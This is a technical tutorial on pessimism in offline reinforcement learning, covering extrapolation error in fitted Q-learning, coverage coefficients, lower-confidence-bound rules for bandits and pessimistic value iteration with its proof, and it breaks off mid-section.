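# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning: from theorems to deep algorithms

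## Learning from a fixed dataset, and why value estimates run too high

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program takes an action, receives a numerical reward, arrives in a new situation and acts again. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. In offline RL, which older papers call batch RL, the program does not act while it learns. It has to find a good policy using only a fixed dataset of another policy's past decisions and their outcomes.

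This setting arises when trial and error is impractical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the examples of a hospital that cannot assign treatments at random to find the best dose and a firm that wants to improve its pricing from old transaction logs without running new experiments. Simulation, RL's usual workaround, helps little here because the patients and customers are part of the environment, and accurate simulators of people are hard to build (Jiang and Xie, 2025, *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*).

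A fixed dataset contains only some of the possible actions, so a learner has to extrapolate to estimate the value of the others. If it always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick actions whose values it has overestimated. Much of the theory and many deep algorithms address this with pessimism, which means judging each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data.

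### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, a distribution $P(s' \mid s,a)$ over the next state, a reward $R(s,a)$ between 0 and $R_{\max}$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted return

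$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

which can never exceed $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) includes a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. It can be pictured as two rooms, left and right, with two actions, "go left" and "go right". Going right from the left room earns 1, and all other moves earn 0. Going right in the right room leaves the agent where it is. The best policy alternates between the rooms and earns 1 on every second step.

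The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the average over the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s'$. For the best policy the average becomes a maximum, $Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')]$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going right from the left room is worth $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.26$, and going left from the right room is worth 0.9 times that, about 4.74. Going right in the right-hand room wastes a step, so its value is only about 4.26.

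### Fitted Q-learning

In a real problem nobody knows $P$, and there are far too many states to list. Fitted Q-learning replaces both with regression. It starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $n$ transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, collected by the behaviour policy, and from a function class $\mathcal{F}$, for instance all the functions that a certain neural network can represent. Beginning with an arbitrary $f_0$, each round computes a label for every transition and fits a new function to the labels by least squares:

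$$f_k = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \Big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} f_{k-1}(s',a')\Big)^2.$$

After enough rounds, the learned policy takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state. Jiang and Xie treat this procedure as the theoretical prototype of Q-learning with deep networks. When actions are continuous, as in robot control, the algorithm can't compute the maximum exactly, so "actor-critic" methods approximate it by training a second network, the actor, to output high-valued actions.

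Each round looks like supervised learning, except that the labels come partly from the previous round's function, a practice RL researchers call bootstrapping. The reward $r$ and next state $s'$ in a label come from the dataset, but the maximum runs over every available action $a'$, including those that the behaviour policy never took in $s'$.

### How the maximum selects unseen actions

Suppose the dataset for the two rooms comes from the shuttling policy, which is optimal. It contains two kinds of transition: going right from the left room (reward 1) and going left from the right room (reward 0). Suppose also that the function class is crude and assigns each action a single value, regardless of the room. Both values start at zero.

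In the first round, the label for "right" is 1 and the label for "left" is 0. In the second round, the label for "right" is 1 plus 0.9 times the highest value in the right-hand room. The data for that room contain only "left", with value 0, but the fitted function also gives "right" the value 1 there, carried over from the other room. The highest value is therefore 1, so "right" becomes 1.9 and "left" becomes 0.9. The next round gives 2.71 and 1.71. The values converge to 10 and 9, although no policy in this problem can earn more than 5.26. The learned policy always goes right, so from the left room it earns 1 once and then stays in the right-hand room forever.

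The final regression error is exactly zero, and a million more transitions from the same shuttling policy would not change any of the values. The mistake comes entirely from the value of going right in the right-hand room, which no transition covers, and bootstrapping has spread it to the values of the recorded actions. In the original version, Fujimoto and colleagues let the labels use only recorded actions. This removes the overestimation, and the recorded pairs get their correct values of 5.26 and 4.74. The policy still fails, because going right is also valued at 5.26 in the right-hand room, so the policy chooses it there.

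The same problem can occur without a crude function class. Even in a table with a separate entry for each room and action, the regression never updates the two entries without data. If those entries start at 8, the learned values are 8.2 for going right from the left room and 7.38 for going left from the right room, and the policy again gets stuck. Starting them at 0, the lowest possible return here, is a minimal form of pessimism. The table then converges to the correct values, and the policy shuttles between the rooms.

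Errors on unseen actions need not lean upward to begin with. The maximum makes them do so. Take ten actions that are all worth 0, with estimates that are each off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The estimates are right on average, yet the highest of them is +1 unless all ten err downward, which happens about once in a thousand cases. How far such errors can spread follows from a bound by Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. Write $\zeta_k$ for the total error after round $k$ and $\delta_k$ for the new error that the regression in that round adds. Then

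$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If each round adds an error of at most $\delta$ for every state and action, the total error can grow to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ at the common setting $\gamma = 0.99$. For actions missing from the dataset, $\delta$ itself has no useful bound, because training never reduces the error there.

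Online RL also overestimates values, but it can usually correct the errors. When an agent overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a worse result than it predicted, and adds that transition to its data. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimation may even help by leading the agent to explore unfamiliar regions. Offline, the agent can't try the action, so it never collects the data that would correct its estimate.

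### The early experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 how badly this could go in practice. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm then in wide use, and trained a DDPG agent on three datasets without letting it act:

- **Final buffer:** everything that another DDPG agent had experienced over 1 million steps of training, with heavy random noise on its actions for variety.
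- **Concurrent:** the growing experience of a second DDPG agent, with both agents learning side by side from the same buffer for 1 million steps but only one of them acting.
- **Imitation:** 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent.

The experiments used five random seeds and evaluated performance every 5,000 steps over ten episodes. In all three settings, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The concurrent setting gives the strongest evidence, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions, yet the passive one did clearly worse in every trial. On the expert data, the agent soon came to prefer actions that the expert never took, because it extrapolated higher values for them.

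Other work from the same period supports this result, which came from one algorithm on a few simulated robots. Kumar and colleagues trained soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard online method, on expert data for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Its returns were negative while its estimated values were enormous, and enlarging the dataset did not help, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting. They also found that an unmodified algorithm often did well on data from a purely random policy. This would be surprising if the quality of the demonstrations were what mattered, but it fits the account above, since a random policy leaves no action untried. On Atari video games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported that existing algorithms, trained on data from a single behaviour policy, performed worse than both that policy and an ordinary online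 learner. These failures occurred in algorithms built for online use, and later algorithms were designed in response to them.

### The D4RL benchmark

Each of these groups made its own datasets, so their numbers are hard to compare. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, published a common set of tasks and data, and most of the deep-learning results on offline RL use it. Every task pairs a fixed dataset for training with a simulator for evaluation only. The best-known tasks are three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with datasets of differing quality:

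| Dataset | Source of the data | Transitions (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialized policy | 1,000,000 |
| medium | a SAC policy whose training stopped early | 1,000,000 |
| medium-replay | everything in the training buffer up to the medium level | 101,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and weaker data | 2,000,000 |

AntMaze tests whether a learner can combine parts of different trajectories, which Fu and colleagues call stitching. A four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze and earns a reward only on arrival. The data contain journeys between other points, so the learner has to join a path from A to B with one from B to C. A method that only imitates whole trajectories cannot do this.

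The D4RL score puts all of these on one scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

For HalfCheetah, the random policy's return is −280.18 and the expert's is 12,135.0. Papers such as *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use these reference values. With them, an agent with a return of 5,000 scores $100 \times 5280.18/12415.18 \approx 42.5$. A score of 100 means different things in different tasks. For the three robots, it matches the return of a SAC agent, so a better policy can score above 100. For AntMaze, it matches an estimate of the highest possible return, so the score is roughly the percentage of attempts that reach the goal. Interpreting a score also requires knowing the dataset, since 42 would be excellent on random data and poor on medium-expert.

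Fu and colleagues also worried about tuning. Researchers had been choosing their settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which a truly offline user cannot do, and the resulting scores were too optimistic. D4RL therefore sets aside some tasks for tuning and others for the final evaluation. It leaves out some difficulties, including highly random environments such as markets and medicine.

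### What the function class must contain

Theorems about offline RL rely on assumptions about the function class $\mathcal{F}$ and about the data. Realizability means that the function class contains the true value function, $Q^\pi \in \mathcal{F}$. Bellman completeness means that the class is closed under the Bellman backup, so $\mathcal{T}^\pi f \in \mathcal{F}$ for every $f \in \mathcal{F}$, where $\mathcal{T}^\pi f$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with $f$ in place of $Q^\pi$.

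Realizability is normally enough in supervised learning, but not in fitted Q-learning, because each round has a different regression target and the function class must be able to express all of them. Jiang and Xie cite a 1996 counterexample in which the procedure diverges when evaluating a fixed policy, even with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-parameter linear class that contains $Q^\pi$. Completeness removes this problem but is awkward to assume. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains that enlarging the class can never harm realizability but can destroy completeness, since each added function brings a new backup that may fall outside the class. A bigger network, the usual remedy for a poor fit, is therefore not guaranteed to help.

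In the two-room example, the class with one number per action has neither property. The full table has both, but it still failed when its empty entries started at 8, because the dataset had no data for those entries.

### Coverage

To say how much data a policy needs, one first has to say where the policy goes. Its occupancy is the discounted distribution of the states and actions it visits,

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr_\pi[s_t = s, a_t = a].$$

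Let $d^D$ be the distribution of states and actions in the dataset. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between the two,

$$C_\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)},$$

and it is infinite if the policy ever does something that the data do not contain.

The simplest case has one state and two actions. If each action makes up half the data, a policy that always takes the first action has $C_\pi = 1/0.5 = 2$. If the split is 90 to 10, the coefficient is 1.11 for the policy that always takes the common action and 10 for the one that always takes the rare action. If the rare action never appears in the data, the coefficient for the policy that always takes it is infinite. Jiang and Xie use the even split to show the benefit of using the Markov structure. Importance sampling, the classical way to evaluate one policy on another's data, reweights whole trajectories, and over 20 steps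 its weights can reach $2^{20}$, more than a million. The coverage coefficient stays at 2 because it compares visits to states and actions rather than whole trajectories.

An exact identity in Jiang and Xie's article explains why occupancy is the right thing to measure. For any function $f$, the error in the value it assigns to a policy is

$$J_f(\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f\big],$$

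where $J_f(\pi)$ is the value read off from $f$ at the start. The bracket is the Bellman error, the amount by which $f$ violates the Bellman equation, and the average runs over the places that $\pi$ visits. The inflated values from the two rooms show it at work. The policy that always goes right has an estimated value of 10 from the left room and a true value of 1. Its Bellman error is 0 on the step that the data contain and $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$ in the right-hand room, where the policy spends 0.9 of its discounted time. The identity gives $0.9/0.1 = 9$, precisely the gap. Regression controls the Bellman error under $d^D$, and the coverage coefficient is the price of carrying that control over to $d^\pi$.

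The worst-case ratio is often too strict. Since only the errors that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can make are relevant, Jiang and Xie also give a refined coefficient,

$$C^{\text{avg}}_\pi = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[(f - \mathcal{T}^\pi f)^2\big]}.$$

When the functions are linear in a set of features and the class is complete, the data need only cover the policy's average feature vector. The coefficient can then be finite even if the policy visits states missing from the dataset.

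Now suppose a learner estimates the value of every policy in a class $\Pi$ by minimizing the Bellman error, and picks the policy with the highest estimate. Jiang and Xie show that, under Bellman completeness and with probability at least $1-\delta$, its output $\hat\pi$ satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi_{\text{cp}}) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\big(\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_\pi\big)\,\log(|\mathcal{F}||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

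for any comparator policy $\pi_{\text{cp}}$ in $\Pi$, optimal or not. The maximum over $\pi$ is the weak point. It demands all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every candidate, however foolish. Fitted Q-learning comes with a similar guarantee and the same demand: the data have to cover the policy it ends up with, and since nobody knows in advance which one that will be, the assumption has to take in all of them. Sometimes no dataset can meet it. If two choices at each of 20 steps lead down a branching tree that never rejoins, some policy has a coefficient above a million, whatever the data.

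Single-policy coverage requires only that $C_{\pi_{\text{cp}}}$ be finite for the comparator. The shuttling data from the two rooms, with equal numbers of both transitions, meet this condition almost ideally, since the coefficient is about 1.05 for the best policy starting in the left room. The coefficient is infinite for the policy that always goes right, which is the one fitted Q-learning chose. The data were sufficient for acting well, but fitted Q-learning failed because it also relied on its estimates for state-action pairs that were not in the data.

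Real logs nearly always look more like this than like thorough exploration. Filling the table's empty entries with zeros gave the right answer here, but real problems rarely divide so neatly into entries with data and entries without, and setting every uncertain value to zero would usually discard too much information. Lower confidence bounds are a more measured form of caution, and conservative Q-learning builds caution into the training of a deep network. The next question is what an algorithm can guarantee when the data cover only some policies.

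## Choosing among options from logged data: the lower confidence bound

A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which the learner picks an action, called an arm, and receives a random reward. Because there are no later states, there is no bootstrapping, and the only source of error is the noise in each arm's average reward. This makes the bandit the simplest problem in which to compare pessimism with its alternatives.

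Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a log covers two arms. Arm A has 10,000 recorded rewards with an average of 0.60, and arm B has 4 with an average of 0.95. The greedy rule picks the arm with the highest average, which is B. But four rewards are weak evidence. If an arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, four rewards from it will all be 1 about 13% of the time.

A confidence interval puts a number on this weakness. Write $R(a)$ for the true mean reward of arm $a$, $\hat R(a)$ for its average in the log, $n_a$ for its number of samples and $k$ for the number of arms. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, use the half-width

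$$b_a = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2n_a}},$$

which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its mean. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every arm's true mean lies within $b_a$ of its average. For two arms and joint 95% confidence, $\log(2k/\delta) = \log 80 \approx 4.38$, and the intervals are:

| Arm | Samples | Average | $b_a$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
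|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| B | 4 | 0.95 | 0.740 | 0.210 | 1 (the highest possible mean) |

The lower confidence bound (LCB) rule picks the arm with the highest $L(a) = \hat R(a) - b_a$, which is A. Even four perfect rewards would give B a lower bound of only 0.26, too low for the rule to pick it. With an average reward of 0.95, B would need 17 samples to overtake A. The rule is this cautious partly because Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the rewards vary. Researchers are still working on sharper intervals. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) keeps the same selection rule and builds a new lower bound from the mathematics of betting.

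### The guarantee in three lines

Let $\hat a$ be the arm that the LCB rule picks and $a$ any comparator. If the intervals hold, then

$$\begin{aligned}
R(a) - R(\hat a) &\le R(a) - L(\hat a) && \text{because } L(\hat a) \le R(\hat a) \\
&\le R(a) - L(a) && \text{because } \hat a \text{ has the highest lower bound} \\
&\le 2b_a && \text{because } R(a) \le \hat R(a) + b_a.
\end{aligned}$$

The LCB rule's loss against any comparator is at most the width of that comparator's own interval. This bound is 0.03 for A and 1.48 for B, though the bound for B is useless because no loss can exceed 1. If B's true mean is 0.95, the rule loses 0.35 by choosing A, which the theorem allows.

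Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, regard the inequality as folklore and credit Buckman and colleagues (2020) with the version for arbitrary comparators. The inequality does not require the options to be single arms, so it also covers whole policies in multi-step problems if one can compute a valid lower bound on each policy's value, which is the hard part in that setting.

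The greedy rule has a weaker guarantee. If it picks $\hat a_g$, the same intervals give only

$$R(a) - R(\hat a_g) \le b_a + b_{\hat a_g}.$$

When the rule is to pick the arm with the highest average, the extra term in the bound is the uncertainty of the chosen arm. A guarantee therefore has to allow for the widest interval among all the arms, just as the guarantee for fitted Q-learning has to allow for the worst case. Arms with few samples are also the most likely to have misleadingly high averages. The guarantee for the LCB rule requires a valid lower bound for every arm, but only the comparator's bound has to be tight.

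### How much data the rule needs

For a policy that always plays one arm, the coverage coefficient is the inverse of that arm's share of the data, here about 1.0004 for A and 2,501 for B. Rashidinejad and colleagues write $C^\star$ for the coefficient of the best arm and assume a log of $n$ independent samples. The best arm should then appear about $n/C^\star$ times, and with high probability it appears at least half that often. Putting this count into the three-line inequality gives

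$$R(a^\star) - R(\hat a) \le 2\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \log(2k/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$, once $n \ge 8C^\star\log(1/\delta)$. The number of arms enters only through a logarithm. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the rule also needs no advance knowledge of $C^\star$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best arm, it needs on the order of $C^\star/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithms.

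The greedy rule can fail badly on the same kind of data. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct a bandit with $n^3$ arms in which the best arm accounts for about 91% of the logged samples. In one scaling, the best arm always gives a reward of 0.8, and every other arm gives 0.84 or 0 with equal chance, for a mean of 0.42. With 1,000 samples and a billion arms, roughly 90 of the samples land on inferior arms, nearly always a different arm each time. About half of those arms have an observed average of 0.84, so the greedy rule almost certainly picks one of them and loses 0.38 in expected reward. The LCB rule subtracts about 0.12 from the best arm's average and about 3.5 from that of any arm with one sample, so it chooses the best arm.

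The construction shows that the greedy rule can fail even with good coverage of the best arm when there are very many thinly sampled alternatives, as there usually are in large action spaces and large policy classes. It does not show that the rule fails forever on a fixed problem, because it adds arms as the log grows. If every arm in a finite set keeps receiving samples, all the averages eventually become accurate.

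### When copying the log works better

Rashidinejad and colleagues found that whether the LCB rule is the best possible under single-policy coverage depends on whether $C^\star$ is below 2, meaning that the best arm makes up more than half of the data.

For $C^\star \ge 2$, no rule can guarantee a loss smaller than about $\sqrt{C^\star/n}$, so the LCB rule is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The proof uses two arms. The common arm has a mean of 1/2. The rare arm makes up a fraction $1/C^\star$ of the log, and its mean is either slightly above or slightly below 1/2. Its $n/C^\star$ samples are too few to detect a gap much smaller than $\sqrt{C^\star/n}$, so any rule will choose the wrong arm with substantial probability in at least one of these cases.

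For $C^\star < 2$, a cruder method does far better: pick the most-played arm and ignore the rewards. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, and it works because each logged sample comes from the best arm with probability above one half. It can fail only if the best arm makes up half of the samples or fewer, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with $n$. If the best arm's expected share is two thirds ($C^\star = 1.5$), the expected loss after 1,000 samples is below $10^{-25}$, while the LCB guarantee for two arms at $\delta = 0.05$ is still 0.16.

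Imitation, however, works only if the best arm is also the most played. If the better arm supplies only 40% of a two-arm log, more data make imitation more certain to choose the wrong arm. Adjusting the LCB penalty cannot combine the benefits of both rules. A very large multiplier turns the LCB rule into the most-played rule, and a multiplier of zero gives the greedy rule. To match imitation's exponential rate at $C^\star = 1.5$, the multiplier would have to grow as a power of $n$. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the LCB rule with such a penalty loses its $1/\sqrt n$ rate at $C^\star = 6$.

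This weakness disappears in contextual bandits, where the learner sees one of $S$ contexts before choosing, for instance a patient's diagnosis before a treatment. With at least two contexts, the LCB rule's expected loss is, up to logarithms, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^\star-1)}{n}} + \frac{S}{n},$$

and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for every $C^\star \ge 1$. The term $S/n$ accounts for contexts in which the log never shows the best action. Even a perfect expert's log can have such gaps, so imitation loses its exponential advantage. The case for the most-played arm is thus special to problems with one state, though it is a useful warning that rewards are not the only information in a log. The behaviour policy's choices are evidence too if there is reason to trust it.

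### Why optimism can tie with pessimism

Xiao and colleagues asked a different question, and at first their answer seems to contradict everything above. They fixed the sample counts and considered rules that pick the arm with the highest

$$\hat R(a) + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_a}}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ gives the LCB rule, zero gives the greedy rule, and a positive $\alpha$ gives the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which is optimistic and which online learners use to explore. Xiao and colleagues judged each rule by its worst-case regret over problems with those counts. Regret is the expected gap between the best arm's mean and the chosen arm's mean.

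All three rules have the same worst-case regret, up to logarithmic factors. No rule can have a worst-case regret much below $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of samples from the least-sampled arm, and every $\alpha$ within the usual confidence range achieves roughly that rate. The least-sampled arm might be the best one or a terrible one, and it has too few samples to tell which. In the two-arm example, the worst-case regret is limited by B's four rewards, however many A has.

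The two papers are consistent because they take the worst case over different sets of problems. Xiao and colleagues allow any arm to be the best, including the one with the fewest samples. Rashidinejad and colleagues consider only problems in which the best arm makes up at least a certain share of the logged data. The case for pessimism therefore depends on assuming that the dataset covers a good arm, not just on the dataset being fixed.

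The three rules also behave very differently on individual problems. The upper bounds of Xiao and colleagues show what each of them requires for low regret:

| Rule | Sufficient condition for low regret |
|---|---|
| LCB | one good arm has many samples |
| UCB | there is a good arm, and every worse arm has many samples |
| Greedy | one good arm and every worse arm have many samples |

UCB does better than LCB when the log contains plenty of data on the bad arms and little on the good ones, because it avoids the arms known to be bad and tries something else. To see how often each condition holds, Xiao and colleagues assumed that a random subset of $m$ arms has unlimited data and the rest have one sample each. LCB then has a better bound than UCB with probability at least $1 - m!(k-m)!/k!$. This minimum is one half for two arms and 0.996 for ten arms with five well sampled.

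Those comparisons use upper bounds, which may be loose, so Xiao and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 arms. LCB did best when the behaviour policy played the best arm, or the tenth-best, 30% of the time and spread the rest evenly. UCB did best when the policy rarely played the top arms. The fraction of randomly generated problems in which LCB beat both other rules rose quickly towards 1 as the number of arms grew. The random subsets are an artificial model of a log, but a realistic log would probably help LCB further, because doctors and firms tend to repeat what they believe works.

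### A criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline rule can come within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem, so this stricter standard cannot settle the matter, although online bandit algorithms can meet an asymptotic version of it.

The proof considers rules for two arms that pick arm 1 if its average reward exceeds arm 2's by some threshold. Many thresholds, including negative ones, have near-optimal worst-case regret. A threshold that favours arm 1 makes mistakes much rarer when arm 1 is better and more frequent when arm 2 is. No single rule can match the best threshold for both of these mirror-image problems, and the ratio of its regret to the best achievable regret grows without limit as data accumulate.

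Xiao and colleagues then divided regret by a different measure of difficulty, the error in estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. Under this criterion, LCB is nearly optimal. Its regret is at most about $\sqrt{\log n}$ times that error, whereas the regret of UCB and the greedy rule can exceed any such multiple.

This result makes the three-line inequality precise, since $b_a$ for the best arm is essentially the error in estimating its value. It is less persuasive as an independent argument for pessimism, because the criterion penalizes a rule less for missing a good arm when that arm's value is hard to estimate, which is exactly the mistake LCB tends to make. Xiao and colleagues accordingly call their result a characterization of pessimism. Someone who cares equally about every missed good arm has no reason to adopt the criterion.

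### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

The LCB rule maximizes the worst-case return, the lowest mean reward that the intervals allow. One could instead minimize the worst-case regret. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all reward functions inside the intervals, the two objectives are

$$\max_a \min_{R \in \mathcal{U}} R(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_a \max_{R \in \mathcal{U}} \Big(\max_{a'} R(a') - R(a)\Big).$$

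When the rewards are known, maximizing return and minimizing regret are the same thing. Jiang and Xie point out that they come apart under uncertainty, because the best arm, and hence the standard for regret, changes with $R$. The two-arm example already shows it:

| Choice | Lowest possible return | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.585 | 0.415, if A is worth 0.585 and B is worth 1 |
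| B | 0.210 | 0.405, if B is worth 0.210 and A is worth 0.615 |
| A or B by a coin flip | 0.398 | 0.207 |

A has a much higher worst-case return, while B has a slightly lower worst-case regret. Choosing between them by coin flip roughly halves the worst-case regret, because at most one arm is the wrong choice in any given case, but it also lowers the guaranteed return by a third. A hospital that must not fall below a certain standard of care has reason to maximize the worst-case return. A firm choosing between two advertisements may care as much about a missed gain as about a loss, in which case regret is the more natural objective. A Bayesian would average over a prior instead of taking a worst case, and might choose an arm that nobody has tried.

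Jiang and Xie recommend analysing an algorithm under the objective it was designed for. Another possible objective is return relative to a fixed reference policy, which *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses to improve on that policy.

The choice matters again when a learner starts from a log but can act afterwards. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) proves that UCB has optimal worst-case regret in this setting, and that LCB does badly when the best arm has the fewest logged samples. LCB does well when regret is measured against an offline reference value instead of the best arm. For rewards that are linear in known features, *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that LCB's regret per round against such a reference shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of logged samples.

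## Pessimistic value iteration and its ensemble versions

The three-line argument for the lower confidence bound also covers whole policies if we have a valid lower bound on each policy's value. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) builds such a bound one decision at a time. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts a bandit-style penalty at every state and action, an approach known as pointwise pessimism. The penalty has a simple formula when values are linear in known features. Deep networks have no such formula, so several deep algorithms use the disagreement among many Q-networks instead.

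### The algorithm

Jin and colleagues work with episodes of $H$ steps instead of discounting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no return can exceed $H$, and each step $h$ has its own value function. The dataset holds $K$ episodes. PEVI sets $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$ and works backwards in time. For $h = H, H-1, \dots, 1$ it does the following:

1. Fit a function $g_h(s,a)$ by regression to the labels $r + \hat V_{h+1}(s')$ from the transitions at step $h$.
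2. Subtract an uncertainty term $b_h(s,a)$ and clip the result to the possible range, which gives $\hat Q_h = \min\{\max\{g_h - b_h,\, 0\},\, H-h+1\}$.
3. Let the policy $\hat\pi_h$ take the action with the highest $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ in each state, and let $\hat V_h(s)$ be that highest value.

Removing $b_h$ gives fitted Q-learning with a finite horizon, and adding $b_h$ instead of subtracting it gives a well-known method for exploring in online RL.

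Write $(\mathcal{T}_h V)(s,a)$ for the expected reward at step $h$ plus the expected value of $V$ in the next state. The theorem has one condition on the penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\big|g_h(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a)\big| \le b_h(s,a) \quad \text{for all } s, a \text{ and } h.$$

The term $b_h$ therefore has to cover only the error of a single regression, not the accumulated error of the value estimate, but it has to do so at every state-action pair, including those missing from the dataset. In a table this is easy, since an unseen pair can get a penalty as large as $H$. In the two-room example, this penalty lowers the two entries without data to 0, the same starting value that let the shuttling policy succeed.

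### The proof

Suppose the condition holds. The first half of the proof shows by induction that PEVI never overrates its own policy. After the last step, the estimate and the true value are both 0. If $\hat V_{h+1} \le V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1}$ in every state, then

$$\hat Q_h(s,a) \le (\mathcal{T}_h \hat V_{h+1})(s,a) \le (\mathcal{T}_h V^{\hat\pi}_{h+1})(s,a) = Q^{\hat\pi}_h(s,a).$$

The first inequality holds because $b_h$ is at least as large as any overestimate from the regression. Clipping at 0 preserves the inequality because the true backup is never negative. The second inequality follows from the induction hypothesis. Since $\hat V_h(s)$ is the value of $\hat Q_h$ at the action that $\hat\pi$ takes, $\hat V_h \le V^{\hat\pi}_h$, and the induction continues down to $h=1$.

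The second half shows that the estimate is not too low along the comparator's path. The regression can err downward by at most $b_h$, and the algorithm subtracts another $b_h$, so $\hat Q_h \ge \mathcal{T}_h \hat V_{h+1} - 2b_h$. Because $\hat\pi$ is greedy, $\hat V_h(s)$ is at least the average of $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ over the actions of any comparator $\pi$. Hence, for every state $s_h$,

$$V^\pi_h(s_h) - \hat V_h(s_h) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[2b_h(s_h,a_h) + V^\pi_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) - \hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\big].$$

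Applying this inequality to its own last two terms, step after step, leaves only the penalties. Together with $\hat V_1 \le V^{\hat\pi}_1$, this gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $J$ is now the undiscounted return over $H$ steps. For a comparator that takes 20 steps with a penalty of 0.05 at each, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 20. Jin and colleagues state the bound against the optimal policy, but the argument doesn't use optimality anywhere, so any comparator will do.

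The bound has the same form as the one for bandits. It includes only penalties along the comparator's path, so the dataset can be arbitrarily sparse elsewhere. Jin and colleagues make no assumption about coverage. They require only that rewards and next states come from the environment in question. The data collectors may have chosen actions in any way, even adaptively from one episode to the next. Poor coverage of the path makes $b_h$ large there, and in the worst case the bound holds but is too loose to be useful. It can also be looser than bounds on whole value functions, since it allows for the worst error at every state-action pair even when no single function could make all those errors at once.

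### Spurious correlation

Jin and colleagues also explain in general terms why a greedy learner fails. Let $e_h = \mathcal{T}_h \hat V_{h+1} - \hat Q_h$ be the amount by which an estimate falls short of its own backup. The loss of any learned policy $\hat\pi$ against the optimal policy $\pi^*$ then splits exactly into three parts:

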